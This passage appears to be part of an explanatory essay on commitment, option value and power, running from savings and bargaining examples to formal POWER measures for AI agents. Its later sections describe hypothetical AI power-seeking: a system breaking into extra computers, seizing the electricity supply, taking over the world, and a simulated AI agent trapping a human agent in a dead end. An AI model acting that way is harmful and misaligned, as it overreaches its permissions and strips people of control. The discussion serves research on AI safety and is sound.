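Self-binding works only if the penalty is large enough. The saver who values later money at 60 per cent needs a penalty of more than 20 pesos to stop her taking 200 early instead of 300 later. Suppose she thinks she values later money at 65 per cent. She then expects to value the 300 at 195, so a penalty of 10, which cuts the early 200 to 190, looks sufficient. When the time comes, she values the 300 at only 180, takes the 190, and is 10 pesos worse off than with no penalty.

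John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, found evidence of this mistake in a trial with 913 people and a different Mindanao bank. Everyone got a savings plan and a free ordinary account. The bank then offered half of them an account with fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Customers set their own penalty for missing a deposit, and the money went to charity. The bank offered another quarter a locked account like SEED. By the date of each person's goal, 130 days away on average, the offer of fixed deposits had raised savings by 429 pesos per person and the offer of a locked account by 148.

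Fifty-five per cent of the customers who signed up for fixed deposits defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most customers either stopped right after the opening deposit or finished the plan, a pattern that bad luck doesn't easily explain. People who seemed more aware of their own impatience were less likely to sign up, but when they did, they set higher penalties and defaulted less. Customers with the locked account fared little better, as 79 per cent never made another deposit. Those who chose to unlock the account at a target sum instead of on a date then couldn't withdraw their opening balance.

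John also reviews similar trials, including one from 2010 in which Filipino smokers could put savings into an account and would lose the money if they failed a nicotine test six months later. The offer raised the share who quit by 3 percentage points, but 66 per cent of those who accepted failed the test and lost 277 pesos on average.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested contracts that penalized people for missing the gym. Many people signed up, and they exercised more. But signing up had little to do with how inconsistent their preferences were, and people who had learned more about their own inconsistency wanted the contracts less. The researchers estimate that offering the contracts made customers worse off overall, and that paying people for each visit would have produced the same amount of exercise more efficiently. So people's willingness to sign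 up for such a contract is poor evidence that it will help them.

### Goals that options do not serve

An agent can do better with fewer options even if it feels no temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer's standard decision-maker, who feels none, judges a menu by its best item. Extra items can't hurt her by themselves, but they help only if one is better than what she already has. If they don't help and also use up resources, she does better without them. Several kinds of goal put an agent in this position.

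An agent may already be in a state that it wants and cannot leave, such as a sea squirt that has cemented itself to a rock, or an agent that wants to be at the dead end of Turner and colleagues' graph and has got there. The ability to leave would be no use to such an agent, and would do harm if the agent could leave by accident, as a robot could if the wind might blow it out of an open door.

An agent may know exactly what it wants and how to get it, as Anna does if she is set on going to Lyon. It may also be short of time. Suppose a worker makes one part an hour and could double her speed by spending five hours fetching a better tool. With T hours left, she makes T parts without the tool and 2(T − 5) with it, so fetching it helps only if she has more than ten hours. In a later essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes. Breaking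 into extra computers might help in principle, but there isn't time.

Other goals can be fully satisfied. Someone who only wants a quart of milk in the fridge has no use for a dairy. More generally, an agent with a good enough alternative has less reason to seek power. Carlsmith imagines an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would then have to live on the run. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money, dislikes stealing and fears getting caught. If she values her job at 6, life on the run with the money at 10 and getting caught at 0, attempting the theft is worth 5 on average, so she should keep her job even if she has no moral objection to stealing.

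### What an option must earn to be worth keeping

Many options cost something to keep, such as rent on an empty workshop or fees for a licence. An agent should keep one only if

p × g > c,

where p is the chance that it will use the option, g is how much better the option will then be than the next best thing it could do, and c is the cost of keeping it. This follows from the expected-maximum formula. Adding an option changes the result only when the new one turns out to be the best, so its average gain is the chance of that times the margin. For two options with worths evenly spread between 0 and 1, the second is better half the time, by 1/3 on average. The product is the 1/6 that the formula gave.

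Suppose the railway offers Anna a refundable ticket for 100 euros or a non-refundable one for 70. The refundable ticket costs 30 euros more but gives her 100 back if she cancels, so it is worth buying only if the chance that she will cancel is above 30 per cent.

An option can leave its holder worse off by tempting her. Suppose a saver has a one in ten chance of an emergency in which access to her money would save her 400 pesos of a moneylender's interest. The right to withdraw is then worth 40 pesos to her on average. If she would also withdraw on impulse half the time, and later judge that she had lost 100 pesos each time, the right costs her 50 pesos on average, so she should lock the account. An exception for documented emergencies, like the Green Bank's, would preserve the 40-peso benefit while preventing the impulsive withdrawals.

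Applying the rule to one option at a time can give the wrong answer, because p and g depend on what else the agent keeps. Someone with two spare keys can throw away either one without loss, but not both. A car and a driving licence are each useless without the other, so someone who has neither and considers them one at a time will get neither. In such cases the agent has to compare whole sets of options.

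An option that an agent will never use has p equal to zero, so it is not worth giving up anything to keep. An agent that values options for their own sake misses this, because it counts everything it could do without considering whether it will do it.

### The robot that stays in the middle

Suppose a robot stands in the middle of an 11-by-11 grid, ten steps from every corner. One corner pays a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there, and no other cell pays anything. The discount rate is 0.9. If the robot walks straight to the corner and stays, the first reward counts 0.9¹⁰, the next 0.9¹¹, and so on. The total is

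0.9¹⁰ / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 3.5.

The robot's empowerment over the next five steps is highest in the middle and lowest in the corners. If it maximizes only that, it stays in the middle forever and earns nothing.

A robot that cares about both may still go to the corner. Suppose it values each bit of empowerment at w per step. Once in the corner, it has about 1.54 fewer bits at every step, and the loss is smaller on the way there. It should still go if w is below about 0.47, so a modest preference for options does no harm here.

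The middle can be a good place to wait. If the robot will soon learn which cell holds the reward, and every cell is equally likely, starting from the middle is worth about 5.8 on average and starting from a corner only 3.9. But if the robot knows that the reward will be in one of the four corners, starting from a corner is worth 4.5 and starting from the middle 3.5. A robot that starts in a corner has a one in four chance of already being at the reward, which outweighs the longer walk to the opposite corner. The best place to wait therefore depends on which goals the robot might be given.

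### How certain does the robot have to be?

Defenders of keeping options open can correctly reply that goals like these are often rare among all possible goals. But in Turner and colleagues' small graph, a very patient agent still prefers the dead end for about a quarter of all possible goals.

People also don't choose their aims at random from all possible goals. Getting milk, finishing an essay by Friday and paying a child's school fees all have a deadline or a point where one has enough. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want AI systems to do are too short to give the systems a reason to acquire resources on a large scale. But he gives exceptions, such as helping a company grow over five years, and warns that a system might end up with longer-term goals than its designers intended.

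Real agents are also never certain of their goals or their routes, so some flexibility is always worth having, but an agent can move and stay flexible. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be in either of two opposite corners, and the robot will learn which in five steps. If it waits in the middle, it gets about 2.06 on average. If it starts walking towards either corner and turns back on bad news, it gets 2.35. Walking is better whenever the chosen corner has more than a 37 per cent chance of being the right one, and one of the two always has at least a 50 per cent chance. The robot gives up very little by walking because it can walk back. If a door locked behind anyone who entered the corner, the robot could walk as far as the door and wait there for the news.

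Uncertainty also limits how much flexibility is worth. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that the milk will still be in the fridge tomorrow, and values having it there at 1. Additional power can be worth at most 0.001 to the agent. If a failed attempt to seize that power would mean losing the milk, the attempt is worth making only if its chance of failure is less than one in a thousand.

Even a gain this small could be enough reason for a superintelligent system to take over the world if it could do so with almost no risk or sacrifice. Carlsmith finds it worryingly plausible that a system will reach that position, but thinks people should try to prevent it and may well succeed.

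## A buyer with tied hands: keeping options open against controlling others

The saver who locked her account gave up an option in order to control her own later behavior. People also give up options in order to control what others do. A woman who can't withdraw her savings can truthfully tell a relative who asks for them that she has no way to get the money.

A car sale shows the effect in numbers. The buyer values the car at 8,000 euros, and the seller would take 4,000. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If they know each other's limits and bargain equally well, they may agree on 6,000 and each gain 2,000. Now suppose the buyer has only 5,000, can't borrow, and lets the seller see this. The seller can accept 5,000 and gain 1,000, or refuse and gain nothing. She sells, and the buyer gains 3,000.

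A buyer who can pay at most 5,000 has fewer options than a richer buyer but more influence over the price. The richer buyer can do everything the poorer one can, including offer 5,000, but the seller knows he could pay more, so she holds out. She gains nothing by holding out against the poorer buyer, because he has no more to offer.

He might not gain more from a lower limit. In experiments with take-it-or-leave-it offers, people often refuse less than about a fifth of the money at stake, even though refusing leaves them with nothing. A limit of 5,000 gives the seller a quarter of the 4,000 that the sale is worth to the two of them, but a limit of 4,100 would give her only a fortieth, which she might refuse.

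### The power to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on cases like this. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of a book on game theory, and that he kept seeing it in practice during the five years he then spent in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

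A buyer who could pay more can commit himself to a lower price. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or keep the house. Lecture slides from the University of Helsinki (2005) equate commitment with "making one's choice set small".

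The bet works only if it can't be cancelled. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party should accept, because a sale at $16,000 would pay him nothing. The buyer could then pay up to $20,000 again. The seller also has to know about the bet before she commits herself to a price.

She may tie her hands too. Suppose the car's seller can bind herself to take no less than 7,000, and neither side sees what the other has done until it is too late. The gains are:

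| | Seller stays flexible | Seller binds herself to 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer stays flexible | Buyer 2,000, seller 2,000 | Buyer 1,000, seller 3,000 |
| Buyer binds himself to 5,000 | Buyer 3,000, seller 1,000 | No sale |

The buyer should bind himself only if he thinks the chance that the seller has already done the same is below one half. Schelling illustrates the danger of both sides binding themselves with letters that cross in the post, each containing a final offer.

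Uncertainty about the seller's minimum is another reason for the buyer to stay flexible. If she secretly needs 5,500, a buyer with a limit of 5,000 loses a car he could have bought for 6,750 by splitting the difference. Binding himself is then worthwhile only if the chance of such a seller is below about 44 per cent. A buyer who can learn her minimum before choosing his limit avoids the problem, much as the dam planner gains by learning first.

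Schelling compares commitment to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about which party to an accident could still have prevented it. A bargainer who commits leaves the other side with the last chance to avoid a bad result. Union leaders may commit themselves this way when they stir up their members before wage talks. If the members would throw out any leader who accepted less than $2 an hour, the employer knows that the leaders can't concede, even if they want to.

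### Bridges and factories

Burning a bridge behind one's own army works the same way. Suppose that keeping a piece of land without a fight is worth 10 to a defender, retreating across the bridge is worth 4, and fighting is worth 2. The attacker gains 5 if the defender retreats and loses 3 if he fights. With the bridge standing, the defender would retreat, so the attacker advances and the defender gets 4. If the defender burns the bridge, he has to fight, so the attacker stays away and the defender gets 10. But if the attacker hasn't noticed the fire, or can't call off the advance, the defender gets 2. Burning the bridge is the better choice if the chance that it stops the attack is above one in four.

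Firms can do something similar by spending money they can't recover. Dixit (1979; published in the *Economic Journal* in 1980) studied an established firm that faces a possible rival. The firm chooses its capacity, the rival decides whether to enter, and then they compete.

Suppose the price of a product is 100 minus the number of units sold. Each unit of capacity costs 30 and has no resale value, and using it to make one unit of product costs another 10. The rival has the same costs and must also spend 150 to enter. If it enters, each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given the other's output.

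| Capacity the firm installs first | Firm's profit if the rival enters | Rival's profit if it enters | Firm's profit if the rival stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 250 | 900 | Rival enters |
| 30 | 450 | 75 | 900 | Rival enters |
| 36 | 432 | −6 | 864 | Rival stays out |

A firm that waits to see what its rival does earns 400. A firm that installs 36 units of capacity in advance earns 864, although it would want less capacity if it had no rival.

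The extra capacity deters the rival because the firm can't sell it. Once the firm has paid for 36 units, it saves only 10 by leaving one idle, so it would run at full capacity even against a rival. If it could sell spare capacity for the 30 per unit it paid, it would cut its output to 20 once the rival arrived. The rival would foresee this and enter. The widget firm had a reason to delay an irreversible investment until it knew the price, but this firm gains because its investment is irreversible.

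The threat also has to be one the firm would carry out. In an earlier model by Michael Spence, firms kept idle capacity to scare off rivals. *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, a set of lecture notes from AUEB in Athens, explains Dixit's criticism that this result relied on a threat the firm would have no reason to carry out. In the notes' example, the firm would never make more than 40 units after entry, so a plant of 50 deters no more rivals than a plant of 40. The conclusion depends on how firms compete. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that an established firm may hold idle capacity in a model where firms compete on price.

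Some investments attract rivals. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of advertising that enlarges the whole market, which a firm should limit if it wants to keep others out. An investment's strategic value depends on how it changes the rival's best choice, and the number of options the firm has given up is a poor guide to that.

### Dahl's definition

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that one person has power over another to the extent that she can get him to do something he wouldn't otherwise do. By this definition, a police officer who makes motorists turn off the road has some power over them, but someone who stands on a street corner and orders them to keep to the right has none, since they were going to do that anyway.

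Dahl measures the amount by

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that the other person does something if the power-holder acts, and p₂ is the probability that he does it if she doesn't. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 per cent, so M is 0.98. The professor has to act before the student responds, and there has to be some connection between them.

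Suppose sellers accept 5,000 from nine in ten buyers who visibly can't pay more, and from two in ten who can. By Dahl's measure, which is the difference between those two rates, tied hands have a value of 0.7. The measure applies to a particular response by a particular person, so it doesn't produce a total. Dahl asks whether a professor who can make ten students sit an exam on a Friday afternoon has more power than the police department that gets half the drivers near his office to obey the parking limit. He thinks any answer would be arbitrary, because nothing tells us how to weigh exams against parking. Adding up reachable futures raises a similar problem.

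Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared Dahl's definition with four others and found that they measure different things. Three voters with equal votes who can't influence one another each have a power of 1/3 by the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote. By Dahl's measure, each has zero power over the others. Riker adds that control over other people's rewards can reduce control over outcomes, because people may unite against someone who can punish them.

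Riker discusses one definition of power over others that still misses the advantage of tied hands. The sociologist Georg Karlsson measured one person's power over another by the difference between the best and worst results the first can give the second. A buyer who will pay up to 8,000 can give the seller a gain of 0 to 4,000. With a limit of 5,000, he can give her at most 1,000. Karlsson's measure therefore ranks the buyer without this limit higher, because it includes how much he could vary her gain but not how she responds to knowing his limit.

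### A recluse, a prisoner and a ruler

A billionaire who lives alone and deals with nobody has a great many reachable futures, since she could buy a newspaper, build a hospital or move to another continent. She also has power over other people by Dahl's measure, which depends on what would happen if she acted. If she offered a builder a million euros, he would probably build her a house, so she has power over him that she doesn't use. She would lose this power only if she were really cut off, for example on a self-sufficient island with no way to contact anyone. Even there, she would still have many futures open to her.

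A prisoner who can choose any of 10,000 books scores about 13.3 on the measure that takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of sure goals. A villager with no books and 1,000 things she can be sure of doing scores about 10. Most people would call the prisoner powerless, and he is powerless by Dahl's definition too, because he can't make the guards do anything. A measure based on reachable futures can match this judgment only if it gives less weight to the difference between two novels than to the difference between staying in prison and leaving it. POWER does this if most of the goals in the distribution concern life outside.

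The prisoner may have one way to influence the government. If he convincingly refuses to eat, it may grant a request it had ignored. He gives up one of the few things he can still do and gains power over people with far more options than he has.

Suppose a queen has to sign whatever her ministers draft. Nine people in ten pay a tax she has signed, and one in ten would pay it if she had not. Dahl's formula gives her a power of 0.8, but she can bring about only one future. Dahl has an answer, which he illustrates with a company president whose every new policy turns out to have come from the head of sales. We can tell that the ministers hold the power by looking at who acted first. The case also shows that p₁ − p₂ measures a person's power only if that person could have acted either way, so power over others requires at least two options at some point, though perhaps no more than two.

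A different constraint on the queen could make her country stronger. If a law obliges her to answer any invasion with her whole army, and the neighbours know she can't set it aside, they may leave her alone. They might attack a queen who was free to negotiate, so the power here belongs to whoever passed the law.

### The option to give up options

Defenders of the reachable-futures account can reasonably reply that the ability to bind oneself is an option. Before he makes his bet, a buyer who can bind himself can end up with the car for 6,000, the car for 5,000, or no car. A buyer who can't bind himself can't get the car for 5,000, so he has fewer reachable outcomes and is worse off for it. When the first buyer ties his hands, he uses up an option to get something he wants, as an investor does when exercising a call. A firm that can sink money into capacity is also better off than one that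 can't.

The reply is correct about a buyer who chose his limit, but it doesn't describe who is stronger at the moment of bargaining. Once the buyer has tied his hands, he has fewer options, yet the seller faces a tougher opponent. On this account, his power was greatest the day before, when the seller might still have got 6,000 from him.

The reply also doesn't cover people who never chose their limits. The buyer who has no more than 5,000 never had the option of binding himself, and he gets the car for the same price. Someone buying for a company with a fixed spending limit may be in the same position.

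Finally, accepting the reply means giving up the idea that adding an option can't reduce what an agent can reach. Suppose the buyer gains the ability to cancel his bet whenever he likes. The seller will now hold out for 6,000, so the buyer can no longer get the car for 5,000. Schelling gives several examples of people who are better off when they can't change their minds. Bank vaults have time locks so that a robber gains nothing by threatening the staff. At Yale, where he taught, instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from students who wanted a better one. If instructors could opt out of the rule, students would press them to do so.

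When other people are involved, the outcomes an agent can reach depend on how those people respond to what they know about its options. An account of power that includes these responses can explain the car sale, but not by counting the agent's own moves. It also can't support general advice to keep options open. Controlling someone else may be worth more or less than staying flexible, depending on, for example, whether the other side is watching and whether it has already committed itself.

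### POWER with more than one agent

The theorems of Turner and colleagues concern a single agent. Stavrianos and Turner extended the POWER measure to several agents in a 2021 post, *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*. A player's POWER is the best average reward it could get across its possible goals, given how the other players behave.

In a simple game, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player can get 1 by continuing to show heads, and the second can get 1 by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although only one of them can win. If both choose at random, neither can get more than 1/2 on average, so the total is 1. Stavrianos proves that whenever the players' rewards add up to a constant, their total POWER is at least that constant, and equals it only when every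 player is already responding as well as possible to the others. As players improve, they have fewer chances to exploit one another's mistakes, and one player's gain in POWER increasingly has to come from someone else.

One reader commented under the post that this was fairly obvious, since playing well in such a game leaves others less room to win. Turner replied that he had at first expected the total to be constant however well people played, and was surprised to find that it wasn't.

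Few real situations are pure contests. Stavrianos suspects that if all the players want the same thing, each could have as much POWER as if it controlled everyone. This would require them to coordinate. Two friends may both prefer one café, but if each expects the other to go to a second café, neither can do better than going there too. A follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats contests and shared goals as the two ends of a scale. The idea that POWER gets scarcer as goals diverge is still a hypothesis for the situations in between.

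The definition also leaves out commitment, as Turner acknowledged in the same discussion. His example was the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who convinces the other that she will tear off her steering wheel wins. POWER can't capture this because it treats the other driver's behaviour as fixed. Likewise, if the seller's behaviour is fixed, taking options away from the car buyer can never raise his POWER.

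Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated two agents in a maze of 31 cells. One, H, represents a human, and the other, A, a powerful AI system. H first learned by itself the best way to pursue each of many random goals. A then learned the best way to pursue its own unrelated goals, while H kept acting as it had learned to.

Although the two agents' goals were unrelated, positions that gave one high POWER tended to give the other low POWER. The correlation was −0.54 for short-sighted agents and −0.32 for patient ones, where −1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions. In these runs the agents could pass through each other. When Harris and simonsdsuo stopped them from sharing a cell, the correlation became −0.45 for both short-sighted and patient agents. Short-sighted agents both did worse when they were next to each other, so they shared an interest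 in keeping apart. Patient agents had more reason to get in each other's way. A's POWER was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was two steps from a cell where it could shut H in. This pattern appeared fairly suddenly once the agents valued a reward one step away at more than about 0.9 of its immediate value.

The result is a small example of how an agent can gain power to pursue its own goals from the chance to limit another agent's power, as the hiders did when they locked away the ramp. It depends on two assumptions that favour conflict. The first is that A learns how H behaves, while H can't adapt to A. The second is that the random goals assign values to combinations of the two agents' positions, so each agent has a stake in where the other stands.

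### An AI system's options and everyone else's

Whether an AI system would gain options at humanity's expense depends on whether its goals and people's goals compete for the same things. If a system invents a cheaper battery, both it and its users can do more. If it takes over the electricity supply to run its own computers, its users lose what it gains. Stavrianos's theorem guarantees this loss only in a pure contest, but Harris and simonsdsuo's maze suggests that agents with unrelated goals may still come into some conflict when they share a space and one adapts much faster.

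Schelling's argument implies that watching only for AI systems that accumulate options would miss a danger. A system that can do only one thing may have great power over people if they know it will do it. A weapon that automatically retaliates against any attack, for example, has only one response and can't be talked out of it. Software may also be unusually good at making credible commitments, because its developers can let others inspect the program and see what it will do.

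Measuring what people can still bring about is more direct. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes giving an AI system the goal of raising a combined measure of people's power. The system would favour actions that score higher on this measure, without always choosing the highest-scoring one. The paper computes the measure by working backwards from possible futures, using a model of how the world responds. It tentatively concludes that this might be safer than giving the system an ordinary goal to maximize. If the model includes how sellers react, the system could work out why the buyer should make his bet. If it models other people poorly, the system might advise him to keep his options open and pay 6,000.

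People can use commitment against an AI system too. If one employee can lift the restrictions on a system, then the system or anyone else who wants them lifted has a reason to persuade or threaten her. If nobody can lift them in less than a week, the threat is much less useful. The drawback is that the company can't change the restrictions quickly even when it has a good reason to.
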